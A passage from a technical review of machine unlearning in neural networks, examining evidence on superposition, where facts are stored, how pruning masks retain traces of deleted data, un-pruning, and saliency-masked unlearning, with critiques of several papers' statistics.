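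Xu and colleagues also show why pruning only the last layer isn't enough. They clustered the outputs of the last two layers of VGG-11 on a collection of small photographs, and the second-to-last layer separated the classes about as clearly as the last one. Someone with access to the weights could therefore tell the classes apart without using the last layer. Deleting the structural group of a single output neuron, which is one row of weights and a bias, would make the network fail on that class but wouldn't remove what the earlier layers learned about it.

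That clustering describes the network before pruning. When Xu and colleagues pruned a class from a CIFAR-10 network and fine-tuned it for five epochs, a membership attack's success rate on the class fell from 95.6% to zero, the same as for a retrained network. But the attack uses only the network's final outputs, so it can't show whether the second-to-last layer still separated the class.

Pruning only the last layer left some accuracy on the unwanted features. Pruning every selected channel in several layers reduced that accuracy to zero, but also damaged the features meant to stay. Sparing the channels that other features used avoided most of this damage. It also left fewer channels to delete in the earlier layers, which detect textures and other simple patterns that many objects share.

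## The view that learned information is spread across shared weights

On a fourth view, the kind of sharing that led Xu and colleagues to spare so many channels is normal. If most neurons serve several skills, deleting the neurons behind one skill damages others, and sparing the shared neurons leaves part of that skill intact. A successful removal would then be weak evidence of where training had stored the information. The evidence for this view comes from small networks built to study sharing, language models trained to have more or less of it, and experiments in which changing unrelated weights worked as well as changing the relevant ones.

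### More features than neurons

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studies why many neurons respond to several unrelated things. It defines a feature, roughly, as a property of the input that a large enough network would represent with a dedicated neuron. A smaller network can represent a feature as a direction, which is a fixed pattern of activity across several neurons. With n neurons, at most n directions can be at right angles to each other, but the number that are nearly at right angles can grow exponentially with n. In superposition, a network uses these extra directions to represent more features than it has neurons.

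Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to represent five features with two neurons. When the features were always present, the network represented the two most important and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, arranged in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. The table shows the share of each feature's squared length that is lost when each neuron is removed, for a pentagon with one corner along the first neuron.

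| Feature | Activity of neuron 1 | Activity of neuron 2 | Lost with neuron 1 | Lost with neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.00 | 100% | 0% |
| B | 0.31 | 0.95 | 10% | 90% |
| C | −0.81 | 0.59 | 65% | 35% |
| D | −0.81 | −0.59 | 65% | 35% |
| E | 0.31 | −0.95 | 10% | 90% |

Deleting neuron 1 removes all of A and most of C and D. B and C then differ only in strength, so the network can't distinguish a strong C from a weak B. Deleting either neuron damages several features.

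This arrangement works because the features are rarely present. The network detects a feature by how closely the activity lines up with that feature's direction. If only A is present, the readings are 1 for A, 0.31 for B and E, and −0.81 for C and D. The activation function removes the negative readings, and a small bias can cancel the 0.31. But if A and C are both present, the reading for A is only 0.19, while the reading for B, which is absent, is 0.62. Two independent features that are each present 10% of the time occur together only 1% of the time, so these errors have little effect overall.

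*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concludes that rare features are natural candidates for superposition, while frequent ones may need cleaner directions. This is a problem for data removal, because one person's details are among the rarest things a model learns.

In a large network, removing a direction can do much less damage to other features than removing neurons. Suppose a feature is spread evenly over 1,000 neurons. Deleting ten of them removes 1% of the feature's squared length, and 1% of every other feature spread in the same way. Removing the feature's direction removes the whole feature, but only 1% of the squared length of a second feature whose direction has a cosine of 0.1 with the first. This is a good reason for recent methods to work with combinations of neurons.

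Elhage and colleagues stress that it is uncertain how much of this carries over to real models. Even in their small networks, some neurons served a single feature. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, adds that neurons that respond to several unrelated things do not prove superposition, since they can have other causes. Selective pruning also hurt performance on code much more than on general text, which could not have happened if every skill used every neuron equally.

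### Two skills in one small network

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, trained small networks on skills whose structure they had designed. Each input has 6 control bits and 18 task bits. Each control bit selects its own three task bits, and the network has to determine whether the number of ones among them is odd. When control bits 0, 1 and 2 are all on, the network has to do this for their nine task bits together, which is a composite skill built on three simpler ones. Control bits 3, 4 and 5 define a second composite skill in the same way.

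Networks seem to learn the composite skill through the simple ones. In a larger version of the task, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite skill when the training data included the simple skills, but none of 40 learned it from composite examples alone, even after two billion of them. Some overlap between skills may therefore exist because one skill uses another, in which case adding neurons would not remove it.

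The two composite skills use different task bits, so neither depends on the other. Michaud and colleagues tried to keep the first and remove the second. They scored each neuron by how much deleting it changed the loss on the first skill, deleted the lowest-scoring neurons, and repaired the network with 1,000 more training steps on the first skill. Even when they had deleted enough neurons that accuracy on the first skill fell below 98% after this repair, a little extra training could often bring back part of the second skill. That amount of training could not have taught the network a composite skill from scratch, so part of what it had learned must have survived among the remaining neurons.

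The amount of overlap varied a lot with the network's width and random starting weights. In some networks, pruning removed the second skill robustly. The same tasks and training procedure can evidently produce either separable or entangled skills, so it is risky to generalise from a single model. Skills can overlap even in a network with plenty of neurons. Michaud and colleagues point out that ordinary training gives a network no incentive to keep each skill in its own neurons.

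### Moving a skill before pruning

Michaud and colleagues then added such an incentive. They trained the network for another 10,000 steps on the first skill alone, minimising

loss on the first skill + λ Σ ‖θ_g‖,

where θ_g contains the incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights of neuron g, and λ is 0.001. This penalty, the group lasso, adds up the lengths of these groups, which are the same groups that the dependency graph finds for hidden neurons. Afterwards they could prune more neurons without losing the first skill, and they could not recover the second at any level of sparsity.

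A calculation with two neurons shows how the penalty can move a skill. Suppose a network has to reproduce its input, using neurons with one incoming weight, one outgoing weight and no activation function. Two neurons can share the work if all four weights are about 0.71, because each neuron then contributes 0.71 × 0.71, or about half. Each group has a length of 1, so the penalty adds up to 2. One neuron with both weights at 1 produces the same output for a penalty of only 1.41, and the other neuron's weights can shrink to zero. (A penalty on the sum of squared weights would be 2 in both cases, so it would not favour either.)

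Deleting the second neuron halves the original network's output but has no effect after training with the penalty. Someone who tested only the later network might conclude that the first neuron had always held the whole skill. Removing a skill cleanly after such training shows where the training moved it, which may not be where the original network held it.

The penalised training also used no examples of the second skill, so it may have erased much of that skill before Michaud and colleagues deleted any neurons. The sparse-training stage of PruneForget has the same problem.

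Michaud and colleagues also pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, while trying to preserve its ability to predict Python code. After a moderate amount of further training on Python, deleting random components worked about as well as deleting those that scored lowest for Python. This is only weak evidence against a separate group of Python neurons, because the retraining could have hidden an initial difference and the gradient-based scores matched the measured effects of deletion only moderately well. They also didn't test what the pruned models could still do apart from Python.

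### Overlap and damage to other knowledge

In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tested directly whether overlap makes unlearning more harmful. They varied the model and kept the data and unlearning method the same, whereas earlier studies had varied the data or the method. They trained six language models, each with 254 million weights, on English Wikipedia. The forget set was the biology articles, about 3.7% of the text.

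To reduce overlap, the researchers reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward neurons in each layer for biology. Training on biology articles could change only the reserved weights. When training on a random tenth of the other articles, they switched off the reserved part so that the model learned to work without it. They trained the whole model as usual on the remaining articles. They applied this procedure to the six models for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of training, respectively.

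Wybitul and colleagues then checked that the procedure had worked by comparing the final layer's activity on biology articles with its activity on unrelated articles. They used three measures of how far apart two sets of points are. All three showed more separation in models that had followed the procedure for longer, with the largest increase between 40% and 60%. As a control, they compared the unrelated articles with articles on neighbouring subjects, such as medicine and chemistry. The procedure treated these two groups the same way, yet they also moved apart, though only a third to a quarter as much. Wybitul and colleagues suspect this is because the neighbouring articles contain some biology.

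They ran three unlearning methods on every model, without giving the methods any information about the reserved weights, and compared the damage when the loss on biology had risen by 0.4. The last column shows how much more the loss on unrelated articles rose in the ordinary model than in the models with the least overlap.

| Method | How it works | Damage in the ordinary model, relative to the least entangled |
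|---|---|---|
| WGA | Raises the loss on the forget set, mainly on confident predictions, while training on the retain set | about 4 times |
| RMU | Pushes internal activity on the forget set in a random direction and holds it steady on the retain set | about 4 times |
| WDR | Trains on the retain set while moving the weights away from their original values | about 1.3 times |

WGA gave the clearest result. RMU did very little damage in any model, and one model with little special training did about as well as the least entangled ones. The differences for WDR were within the margin of error.

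This is good evidence that overlap increases the damage from unlearning, but Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training may have changed other properties of the models. The training concentrated biology in a small part of each network, and that alone might have made biology easier to remove. Their check also measured activity in the final layer, which does not show how many weights two subjects share, as with mathematics and programming in Llama 3.

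### Editing facts away from where the model recalls them

Removing learned information can damage other abilities because they share weights. Editing experiments test whether a change works in the same place where the model stored the information. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared these two locations in GPT-J, a language model with six billion weights.

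Causal tracing is a method for locating facts in a language model. Given the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", a model assigned "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the name of the building reduced this to 0.001. Causal tracing then copies activity from the undisturbed run into the noisy run, a few layers at a time, and measures how much of the lost probability returns. If copying one set of layers raised the probability to 0.5, the tracing effect would be (0.5 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001), or 0.54.

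Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts, then used ROME, which edits the outgoing weights of one feed-forward layer, to replace each fact with a false one, repeating the edit at several layers. They tested whether edits succeed more often where the tracing effect is large, as they should if tracing finds the best place to edit. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, where ROME is normally applied in this model, and close to zero at most layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

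These figures are less decisive than they look, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. Other editing methods and goals left more variation. Across all the combinations Hase and colleagues tried, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. One of the goals was to erase a fact by making the true answer less likely, which is close to unlearning.

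Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that other layers contribute. They summarise their hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." If so, a successful edit is weak evidence of where the fact was stored before the edit. They studied only short factual statements, so their findings may not apply to skills.

### Forgetting through unrelated weights

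Lee and colleagues tested the corresponding claim for unlearning in two language models with seven and eight billion weights. They used 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors, a tenth of which formed the forget set. Three localisation methods each selected about 10% of the feed-forward neurons as the most relevant to the forget set. They then applied unlearning only to the outgoing weights of those neurons.

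Each unlearning attempt received a score for how well it combined forgetting with retention. The score is the area under a curve of retention against forgetting, plotted by mixing the original and unlearned weights in different proportions, so higher is better. Choosing neurons at random scored 0.529 on Llama and 0.582 on OLMo. The localisation methods scored between 0.491 and 0.525 on Llama, and between 0.508 and 0.542 on OLMo.

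These methods might simply have chosen the wrong neurons. To rule that out, Lee and colleagues decided in advance where the model would store the facts:

1. They trained a model on the retain set only.
2. They picked 10% of the feed-forward neurons at random and trained the model on the forget set, changing only the outgoing weights of those neurons.
3. They unlearned the forget set from this model in two ways, either by changing the same weights or by changing those of a different random 10%.

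The table gives the area scores, averaged over five random selections. NPO makes the forget-set answers less likely than they were in the original model, and DPO trains the model to prefer answers such as "I don't know".

| Method | Llama, storage weights | Llama, other weights | OLMo, storage weights | OLMo, other weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
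| DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

The storage weights did better in four of the eight comparisons and worse in the other four, and no difference exceeded 0.007. A test with invented personal records gave a similarly small gap, 0.482 for the storage weights and 0.473 for the others.

When Lee and colleagues changed only the other weights, the model forgot just as well by this measure, even though the storage weights kept their trained values. Undoing those changes would have restored every fact. A successful removal therefore doesn't show that the changed weights stored the information. The experiment also shows that the measure, which depends on the text a model produces, can miss information that is still in the weights.

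Lee and colleagues also trained each feed-forward layer to reproduce the output of the corresponding layer in the model from step 1, which had never seen the forget set. Training the unrelated weights worked about as well as training the storage weights, presumably because the changes to the unrelated weights cancelled what the storage weights contributed. So the fact that these methods train on the model's final output may not fully explain the earlier result.

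Lee and colleagues had confined the facts to a known tenth of the neurons, so their result doesn't show that ordinary training spreads information out. It supports a different objection to inferring where a fact is stored from the effects of removing parts of a model, and this objection would hold even if every fact had a single location. They leave open whether the result applies to models trained in the usual way, with all weights free to change.

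### Looking up a fact and passing it on

In *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), Guo, Syed and colleagues say they think location can help if researchers find the layers that look a fact up. They argue that methods such as causal tracing measure effects on the output, and so favour components that pass the fact on to the answer. To find the lookup layers, they used a collection of 1,567 athletes and trained simple classifiers to read an athlete's sport from the activity after each layer. They then chose the feed-forward layers where the classifiers' accuracy rose sharply.

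Next they trained only those layers to give a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes. For comparison, they changed an equal number of weights chosen by tracing or at random, and also tried changing the whole model. The results are averages over three models with seven to nine billion weights:

- When Guo and colleagues switched to multiple-choice questions, models edited at the lookup layers gave the new answer much more often, by a margin of more than 40 percentage points.
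- After retraining on the true sports of half the edited athletes, as much as 63% of the forgotten information about the other half returned in models edited by tracing, compared with about 20% in models edited at the lookup layers.
- In the early layers of models edited by tracing, classifiers could still identify the original sport almost perfectly.

Guo and colleagues also ran a version closer to pruning, in which they could only set weights to zero. For the same number of weights removed, removing them from the lookup layers again gave the most robust results.

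The advantage was much smaller when the task was to change the sport of every athlete who played a given sport, such as basketball, and most ways of choosing weights did about equally well. The relearning comparison also covers only the individual athletes, because the facts in the other tasks were too easy or too hard to relearn regardless of which weights had been changed. The classifier evidence is partly circular, because similar classifiers were used to choose the lookup layers.

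These findings are compatible with those of Lee and colleagues, who did not test whether the facts returned after further training. Changing unrelated weights may hide a fact just as well as changing the lookup layers does, but less durably. Guo and colleagues had separate evidence of where the lookup took place before they changed anything. Their results support using such evidence to decide where to unlearn, but they don't justify inferring where a fact was stored from its successful removal.

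Later tests give this reply mixed support. In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) compared their own way of choosing weights with ten others, including one that draws partly on *Mechanistic Unlearning*. That method did worse than random choice on facts about invented authors, under both unlearning objectives tested. It did better on the personal details that Boglioni and colleagues had planted in known weights, where it was the strongest of three rivals under one objective and beat Qian and colleagues' own method under another.

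Qian and colleagues also planted facts in known parts of a model and found that a localisation score identified the right part almost perfectly. But intervening where the fact was stored worked better for only 17 of 36 facts. Training a small set of added weights worked better for 35 of the 36, so knowing where a fact was stored hardly helped in choosing an intervention.

Other recent results favour localisation. Torkzadehmahani and colleagues (2025) report in *Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization* that their method of finding the critical weights gave better results than earlier methods. *Where, What, and How to Forget* measured how concentrated hazardous knowledge is in three language models by swapping activity between hazardous questions and harmless versions of them, in both directions. The most influential fifth of the modules (individual weight matrices)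 accounted for 47% to 58% of the total effect, and the top two-fifths for 70% to 79%.

An even spread would have given 20% and 40%, so the effect was concentrated, but about half of it still came from the other four-fifths of the modules. In the largest model, changing the most relevant 1% of the weights cut accuracy on hazardous questions from 62.1% to 41.2% and preserved 96.1% of general performance. Changing 5% lowered accuracy only slightly further, to 38.8%, and preserved 91.8% of general performance. Swapping activity identifies the modules that influence the answer, so the objection that Guo and colleagues raised against tracing also applies here.

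## Does the pruning pattern itself keep traces of deleted data?

Most unlearning methods change the surviving weights of a sparse network and leave the pruned ones at zero. If the forget set helped decide which weights to prune, the pattern of pruned weights, called the mask, could keep some of the forget set's influence even after the surviving weights have lost it. This is a particular problem when pruning comes before unlearning, because the mask is then chosen while the forget set still fully influences the network. If the mask keeps much of that influence, sparsity alone can't bring the network close to one retrained without the forget set, and the method of choosing the mask also matters.

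Suppose magnitude pruning has to delete the smaller of two weights. After training on all the data they are 0.30 and 0.32, so pruning keeps the second. Without the forget set they would have been 0.30 and 0.28, and pruning would have kept the first. An unlearning method may correctly lower the second weight to 0.28, but the first stays at zero, although retraining without the forget set and pruning again would have kept it.

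A mask can in principle hold a lot of learned information. *How many winning tickets are there in one DNN?* (Grosse and Backes, 2020) mentions earlier work that produced capable networks by choosing which random weights to keep, without training any of them. But that work optimised the masks for the task, which ordinary pruning doesn't do, so an ordinary mask may hold much less information about a particular forget set.

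### Three ways of choosing a mask

Jia and colleagues compared three pruning methods on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, with fine-tuning as the unlearning method:

- One-shot magnitude pruning, which they used in their main experiments, trains the dense network and then deletes the smallest weights in a single step.
- SynFlow prunes before training and uses no data. It scores a weight by adding up the strengths of all the paths from input to output that run through it, where the strength of a path is the product of the absolute values of its weights. It deletes the weights with the lowest scores.
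- Iterative magnitude pruning trains the network, deletes the smallest fifth of the remaining weights, resets the others to their values from early in training, and repeats. *Unlearn Sparse*, the code for these experiments, resets them to the eighth epoch. Reaching 95% sparsity takes about 14 rounds, since 0.8¹⁴ is about 0.04, and every round includes another training run on data that still contains the forget set.

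One-shot pruning and SynFlow both gave a higher forget-set error and a higher membership inference score than the dense network, which brought them closer to retraining. Iterative pruning had the best test accuracy but did not improve unlearning, and its unlearning scores got worse as sparsity rose. A very sparse network is therefore not necessarily easier to unlearn from. The error bound doesn't obviously explain this, since it doesn't depend on how the mask was produced.

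Jia and colleagues think iterative pruning unlearns less well because it relies most heavily on the training set, including the forget set, so its masks carry the most influence from that data. This is plausible, because each round resets the weights and only the mask carries over to the next. But if dependence on the data were the main problem, SynFlow, which prunes without using data, should have done best. Instead, one-shot pruning generally came closer to retraining than SynFlow did, even though it chose its mask from weights trained on the forget set.

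The methods differ in other ways that could explain the result. *Sparse Training from Random Initialization* (Adnan, Jain et al., 2025) found that an iteratively pruned network stays close to the dense network it came from, meaning that the loss stays low along a straight line between their weights, after correcting for a known side effect of averaging two networks. Fine-tuning had already worked badly on the dense network, so it may work badly on a close sparse copy whether or not the mask holds traces of particular images. However, this wouldn't explain why the scores got worse as sparsity increased.

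Accuracy could also contribute. If the forget set was a random sample of images, a more accurate network would misclassify fewer of them even if it retained no information from them. An experiment could separate these explanations by running iterative pruning on the retain set alone, training the resulting sparse network on all the data, and then unlearning the forget set. If unlearning still worked badly, traces of the forget set in the mask could not be the reason.

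The main results of Jia and colleagues can't settle this question either. In *Unlearn Sparse*, the commands for retraining and fine-tuning a sparse network both load a ready-made mask. If the two networks share a mask, they also share any influence of the deleted data that it keeps, so a small gap between them doesn't show that the mask is free of that influence.

### Un-pruning

In *The Right to be Forgotten in Pruning*, Yang Xiao and colleagues argue that people have a right to withdraw their data's influence on the mask as well as on the weights. They call this un-pruning. The standard is a network that someone has retrained without the forget set and then pruned again. Their algorithm tries to reach the same mask with less computation:

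1. Give every pruned weight a random non-zero value. Xiao and colleagues found that most unlearning methods would otherwise leave these weights at zero.
2. Run any unlearning method on the whole network, which is now dense.
3. Restore a fixed share of the pruned weights, choosing those that are now largest, and set the rest back to zero.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 several times.
5. Delete the smallest weights until the network is as sparse as it was at the start.

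If six of a network's ten weights are pruned and each round restores one, six weights are in use after two rounds. The last step deletes the two smallest, so at most two of the four original survivors can be deleted. A restored weight stays only if it is larger than at least one of those four, which the original pruning kept because they were large.

Chance also affects which weights return. If the unlearning step changes the weights only a little, the largest revived weights will mostly be those that received the largest random values. Xiao and colleagues got closer to the reference mask when they gave each pruned weight its original starting value instead. They attribute this to a more stable distribution of weights, but it would also happen if the reference network began from the same starting values and those values largely determined its mask.

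### What an overlap of 58% means

The case for un-pruning begins with an experiment by Xiao and colleagues. They pruned 60% of a ResNet-18, then deleted 5% of the training data, retrained and pruned again. The pruned positions in the two networks overlapped by only about 58%, and the researchers concluded that the pruning mask depends on the data.

Two random masks would overlap a good deal too. If each prunes 60 of 100 weights at random, they share 36 pruned positions on average, which is 60% of the positions each mask prunes. Researchers often use intersection over union instead, which divides the shared positions by all those that at least one mask prunes. Here that is 36 out of 84, or 43%. Xiao and colleagues don't say how they calculated the 58% overlap. In this example, 58% would be slightly below chance by the first measure and well above it by the second.

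| Definition of overlap | Average for random masks | Highest possible | Share of pruned positions in common if overlap is 58% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared positions as a share of one mask's pruned positions | 60% | 100% | 58% |
| Intersection over union | 43% | 100% | 73% |
| Shared positions as a share of all weights | 36% | 60% | 97% |

The first definition is the most natural reading of "overlap of pruned indexes", and under it the two masks are no more alike than random ones. Under the second, they are clearly more alike than random masks. The third matches a formula the paper prints for a later measure, but it would make the masks almost identical, which can't be what Xiao and colleagues meant. They write that most of the pruned positions differ, which isn't true under any of the three definitions.

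The 60% overlap expected from random masks assumes that pruning removes the same share of every layer. If half of the weights are in layers that lose 90% of them and the other half are in layers that lose 30%, the network still loses 60% overall. But random masks with those layer pruning rates would share 75% of their pruned positions.

### Different masks from the same data

Xiao and colleagues don't report how much two masks differ when the data stay the same, which one needs to know to show that the deleted data changed the mask. They state in an appendix that only the training data differed between their runs, and they list a single random seed, 42. This suggests that the networks had the same starting weights, although the appendix covers runs with 20% of the data deleted, not 5%. Even with the same seed, removing images changes which examples are grouped into each training batch from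 the first steps onward.

Starting weights matter because two networks can compute the same function with their neurons in different orders, so masks that keep the same useful weights may keep them in different positions. Adnan and colleagues took a mask from one trained network and used it to train another from different starting weights, which gave poor accuracy. They then matched the neurons of two dense networks by how similarly the neurons responded to the training data, and reordered the mask to fit. Accuracy improved on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and on CIFAR-10 the benefit grew with sparsity. *Bespoke vs. Prêt-à-Porter Lottery Tickets* (2020) avoids the problem by measuring overlap only between networks with the same architecture and starting weights.

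Grosse and Backes had already run something close to the missing control. They chose five sets of starting weights and ran iterative pruning five times from each, always on the same data. Runs from the same weights differed only in the randomness of training, such as the order of the examples. The masks overlapped barely more than they would by chance. In a small network that lost 90% of its weights on CIFAR-10, the overlap expected by chance was about 5%, and the overlaps in the larger inner layers were close to that. The results for ResNet-18 were similar.

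When Grosse and Backes partly fixed the randomness of training, the overlap between pruning masks rose above chance, even for networks trained on different datasets. Without this control, masks from networks trained on identical data can differ as much as random ones. The networks were trained for only 15 epochs, and longer training might change the figures somewhat. Still, a low overlap after deleting 5% of the data is poor evidence that those data shaped the mask.

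This makes a single repruned mask a questionable target, though it doesn't show that masks are free of traces. Under Yoon and colleagues' strict definition, an unlearned model should be typical of the models that retraining could produce. Two networks retrained without the forget set might have very different masks, and would then fail a test that required their masks to match. A better test would produce masks from the full data and from the retain set, using many seeds for each, and compare the overlap between the two groups with the overlap within the full-data group.

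### How well un-pruning works

Xiao and colleagues report that, on the smaller datasets, un-pruned networks were closer to the reference than the original network was in both their masks and their accuracy on the forget set. Structured pruning gave better results than unstructured pruning. At 95% sparsity, un-pruning took between 48 seconds and half an hour, depending on the unlearning method, while retraining and repruning took almost 11 hours.

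Much of the overlap would be expected by chance. In a vision transformer with 41% of its weights pruned, the un-pruned mask shared 64% of its surviving weights with the reference, and the intersection over union was 46%. Random masks would average 59% and 42%. In a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet with 19% pruned, the figures were 85% and 84%, against 81% and 68% for random masks. The 85% and 84% are inconsistent, because equally large masks that share 85% of their surviving weights have an intersection over union of only 74%. The paper doesn't give the original mask's overlap with the reference for either network, so it is unclear whether un-pruning helped.

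In these two experiments, accuracy was within 2.4 points of the reference on the test set and 1.2 points on the forget set, but similar accuracy is weak evidence that the masks match.

Xiao and colleagues also tried to reconstruct training images from a ResNet-18 with 40% sparsity. After un-pruning with a fifth of the data deleted, the distance between reconstructed and real images rose by 9%, and their structural similarity score fell from 0.44 to 0.38. This is consistent with the network having lost information about its training data, but un-pruning changes the surviving weights along with the mask, and the comparison doesn't separate the two. Running the same unlearning method with the mask held fixed would show how much the new mask contributed. The scores are also for training images in general, so random damage to the network could have had a similar effect.

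Xiao and colleagues also claim that the difference between un-pruning and repruning grows with sparsity. Their bound is almost the same as the one from Jia and colleagues, who concluded from theirs that error shrinks with sparsity. The table gives the divergence between the distributions of the masked weights, which is supposed to confirm the new claim. Lower values mean a closer match to the reference.

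| Unlearning method used | 40% sparsity | 60% sparsity | 95% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original sparse network) | 19.06 | 19.68 | 21.79 |
| Fisher forgetting | 16.47 | 16.85 | 15.09 |
| Certified unlearning, which aims at a formal guarantee | 16.49 | 19.32 | 19.08 |
| Four other methods | 19.03–19.06 | 19.57–19.68 | 21.54–21.79 |

The divergence rises steadily for the four other methods, but their results hardly differ from those of the original network, where divergence also rises without any un-pruning. Fisher forgetting did best overall, and its divergence was lowest at 95% sparsity. The table therefore supports neither the claim nor the opposite reading of the bound.

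One of the four methods, WoodFisher, is an approximate form of influence unlearning. Its divergence matches the original network's to two decimal places at every level of sparsity. The ImageNet and transformer results also used WoodFisher, so those overlaps may mostly reflect the mask the network had before un-pruning.

### How far to trust membership inference

Xiao and colleagues planned to judge un-pruning by membership inference, but found the attack unreliable. Researchers train the attack on retain-set images, labelled as seen, and test-set images, labelled as unseen, then apply it to the forget set. One version, which used only whether the network classified an image correctly, did little better than guessing. With four others, based on measures such as confidence, changing the ratio of seen to unseen images by up to 5% could move the score anywhere between 0 and 1.

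A likely reason is that the attack had almost no information for telling seen images from unseen ones. Suppose the network is equally confident about both. An attack trained on 1,010 seen and 990 unseen images does best by calling everything seen, which gives a score of 0. If the numbers are reversed, it does best by calling everything unseen, and the same network scores 1. Measuring how well the attack ranks unseen images above seen ones would avoid this, because the result doesn't depend on how many there are of each.

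Jia and colleagues trained their attack on equal numbers of seen and unseen images. Its scores for their retrained dense network varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.14 points, but averaged only about 13%, even though that network had seen none of the forget images. The attack was therefore consistent but not very sensitive. Forget-set error also showed no benefit from iterative pruning, so their comparison of pruning methods doesn't rest on the attack alone.

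## Does success depend on which weights are changed?

Localised unlearning changes only the weights marked by a mask. Researchers usually choose these weights with a score meant to show where the unwanted information is. Successful unlearning is not enough to show that the score is accurate, because the method might have done equally well on other weights, and changing only part of a network tends to protect its other abilities wherever that part is.

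Testing the score requires a control. A researcher runs the same method twice from the same trained model, with the same data, number of steps and number of changeable weights. One run uses the weights chosen by the score, and the other uses different weights. Only a difference between the results is evidence that the choice of weights mattered.

It also matters where the comparison weights come from. Drawing them at random from the whole network tests the full selection, including the choice of layers, while drawing as many from each layer as were selected by score tests only the choice within layers. Earlier results are mixed on whether the choice of weights matters. Lee and colleagues found no advantage in changing the weights where they had stored the facts, but PruneForget did clearly worse when Tai and colleagues replaced its scores with random ones.

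### Saliency masks

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SalUn*, proposed saliency masks as an alternative to sparsity. They argued that the right pattern of zeros is hard to find for a large model, and that some users would not accept a sparse model's lower performance. SalUn keeps every weight. It computes the gradient of the loss on the forget set and marks the weights where its absolute value is largest. With the usual settings for CIFAR-10, it marks half of the weights. It then gives each forget image a random wrong label and trains the network on these images and the retain set, changing only the marked weights.

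A large gradient means that a small change to the weight would strongly affect the loss on the forget set. Selective pruning and synaptic dampening also divide by the weight's importance to other data. SalUn doesn't, so a weight that matters equally to every image can rank as high as one that matters only to the forget set.

Fan and colleagues reported a gap of only 0.2 points from retraining when the network had to forget random CIFAR-10 images. That result is for the whole method, and the random labels could account for it even if the mask contributed nothing.

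### The same method with different masks

Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, tested whether SalUn's choice of weights matters. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and made it forget one class at a time, for ten classes in each dataset. Every run used SalUn's random labels for ten epochs. The runs differed only in the mask that determines which weights can change. They used SalUn's own mask, a random mask of the same size drawn from the whole network, or no mask.

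Accuracy on the forgotten class fell to zero with all three masks. Habbati and colleagues also tested whether the class was still recognisable inside the network. They averaged the activity in the second-to-last layer over five images of the class, and measured the percentage of new images of that class whose activity was closer to this average than to the averages for other classes. The table gives this percentage, averaged over three runs per class.

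| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency mask | 93.2 | 25.5 |
| Random mask | 93.9 | 26.7 |
| No mask | 93.6 | 27.4 |
| Retrained without the class | 41.5 | 25.5 |
| Untrained network | 25.5 | 22.4 |

On CIFAR-10, the mask made no meaningful difference. Failing to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists, so Habbati and colleagues set a margin of five points in advance and tested whether the differences were reliably smaller. They were, and the largest was 0.6 points. In a smaller check on three classes, masks covering 10% to 70% of the weights gave similar results.

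These results are evidence against using saliency to find where a class is stored, but they come only from versions of a method that fails the recovery test. The original network's recovery rate on CIFAR-10 was 94.3%, so random labelling had removed almost nothing that this test could detect, whichever weights it changed. The choice of weights might still matter for a method that passes the test.

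Training could also work around the mask, because it could still alter the output of every channel. A channel in the last stage of ResNet-18 can have 4,608 incoming weights. A random mask that leaves half the network trainable lets about 2,300 of them change, and one that leaves 10% trainable lets about 460 change. A mask that froze some channels completely would be a stricter test.

### Where the gradients are

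Habbati and colleagues attribute their result to where the gradients are concentrated. Before they applied any mask, about 92% of the squared length of the forget-set gradient on CIFAR-10 was in the output layer and the last two of the network's four stages. They argue that all the masks therefore act on much the same part of the network.

But most of the network's weights are in that part anyway. The table compares the shares. The share of the weights is calculated from the paper's figures for the saliency mask.

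| Part of ResNet-18 | Share of weights | Share of squared gradient | Share of saliency mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer and stages 1 and 2 | 6% | 8% | 8% |
| Stage 3 | 19% | 9% | 21% |
| Stage 4 and output layer | 75% | 83% | 72% |

The later part of the network contains about 94% of the weights, so it would have about 94% of the total squared gradient if every weight had the same squared gradient. The measured share was slightly lower on CIFAR-10, at 92%, and only 81% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 gradients are somewhat concentrated in stage 4 and the output layer, but the 92% is mostly due to how many weights the later part contains. A random mask also puts about 94% of its weights there. The masks act on the same region, as Habbati and colleagues argue, but mainly because few of the network's weights are outside it.

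### How much the masks differ between classes

Habbati and colleagues also conclude that SalUn selects largely the same weights whichever class it has to forget. Their evidence is an index of 0.09 to 0.11, which they call class specificity. It is

(J − J₀) / (1 − J₀),

where J is the intersection over union of the masks for two different classes, and J₀ is the value expected by chance, which is 1/3 for masks that cover half the network. On CIFAR-10 J averaged 0.397, which gives an index of about 0.10.

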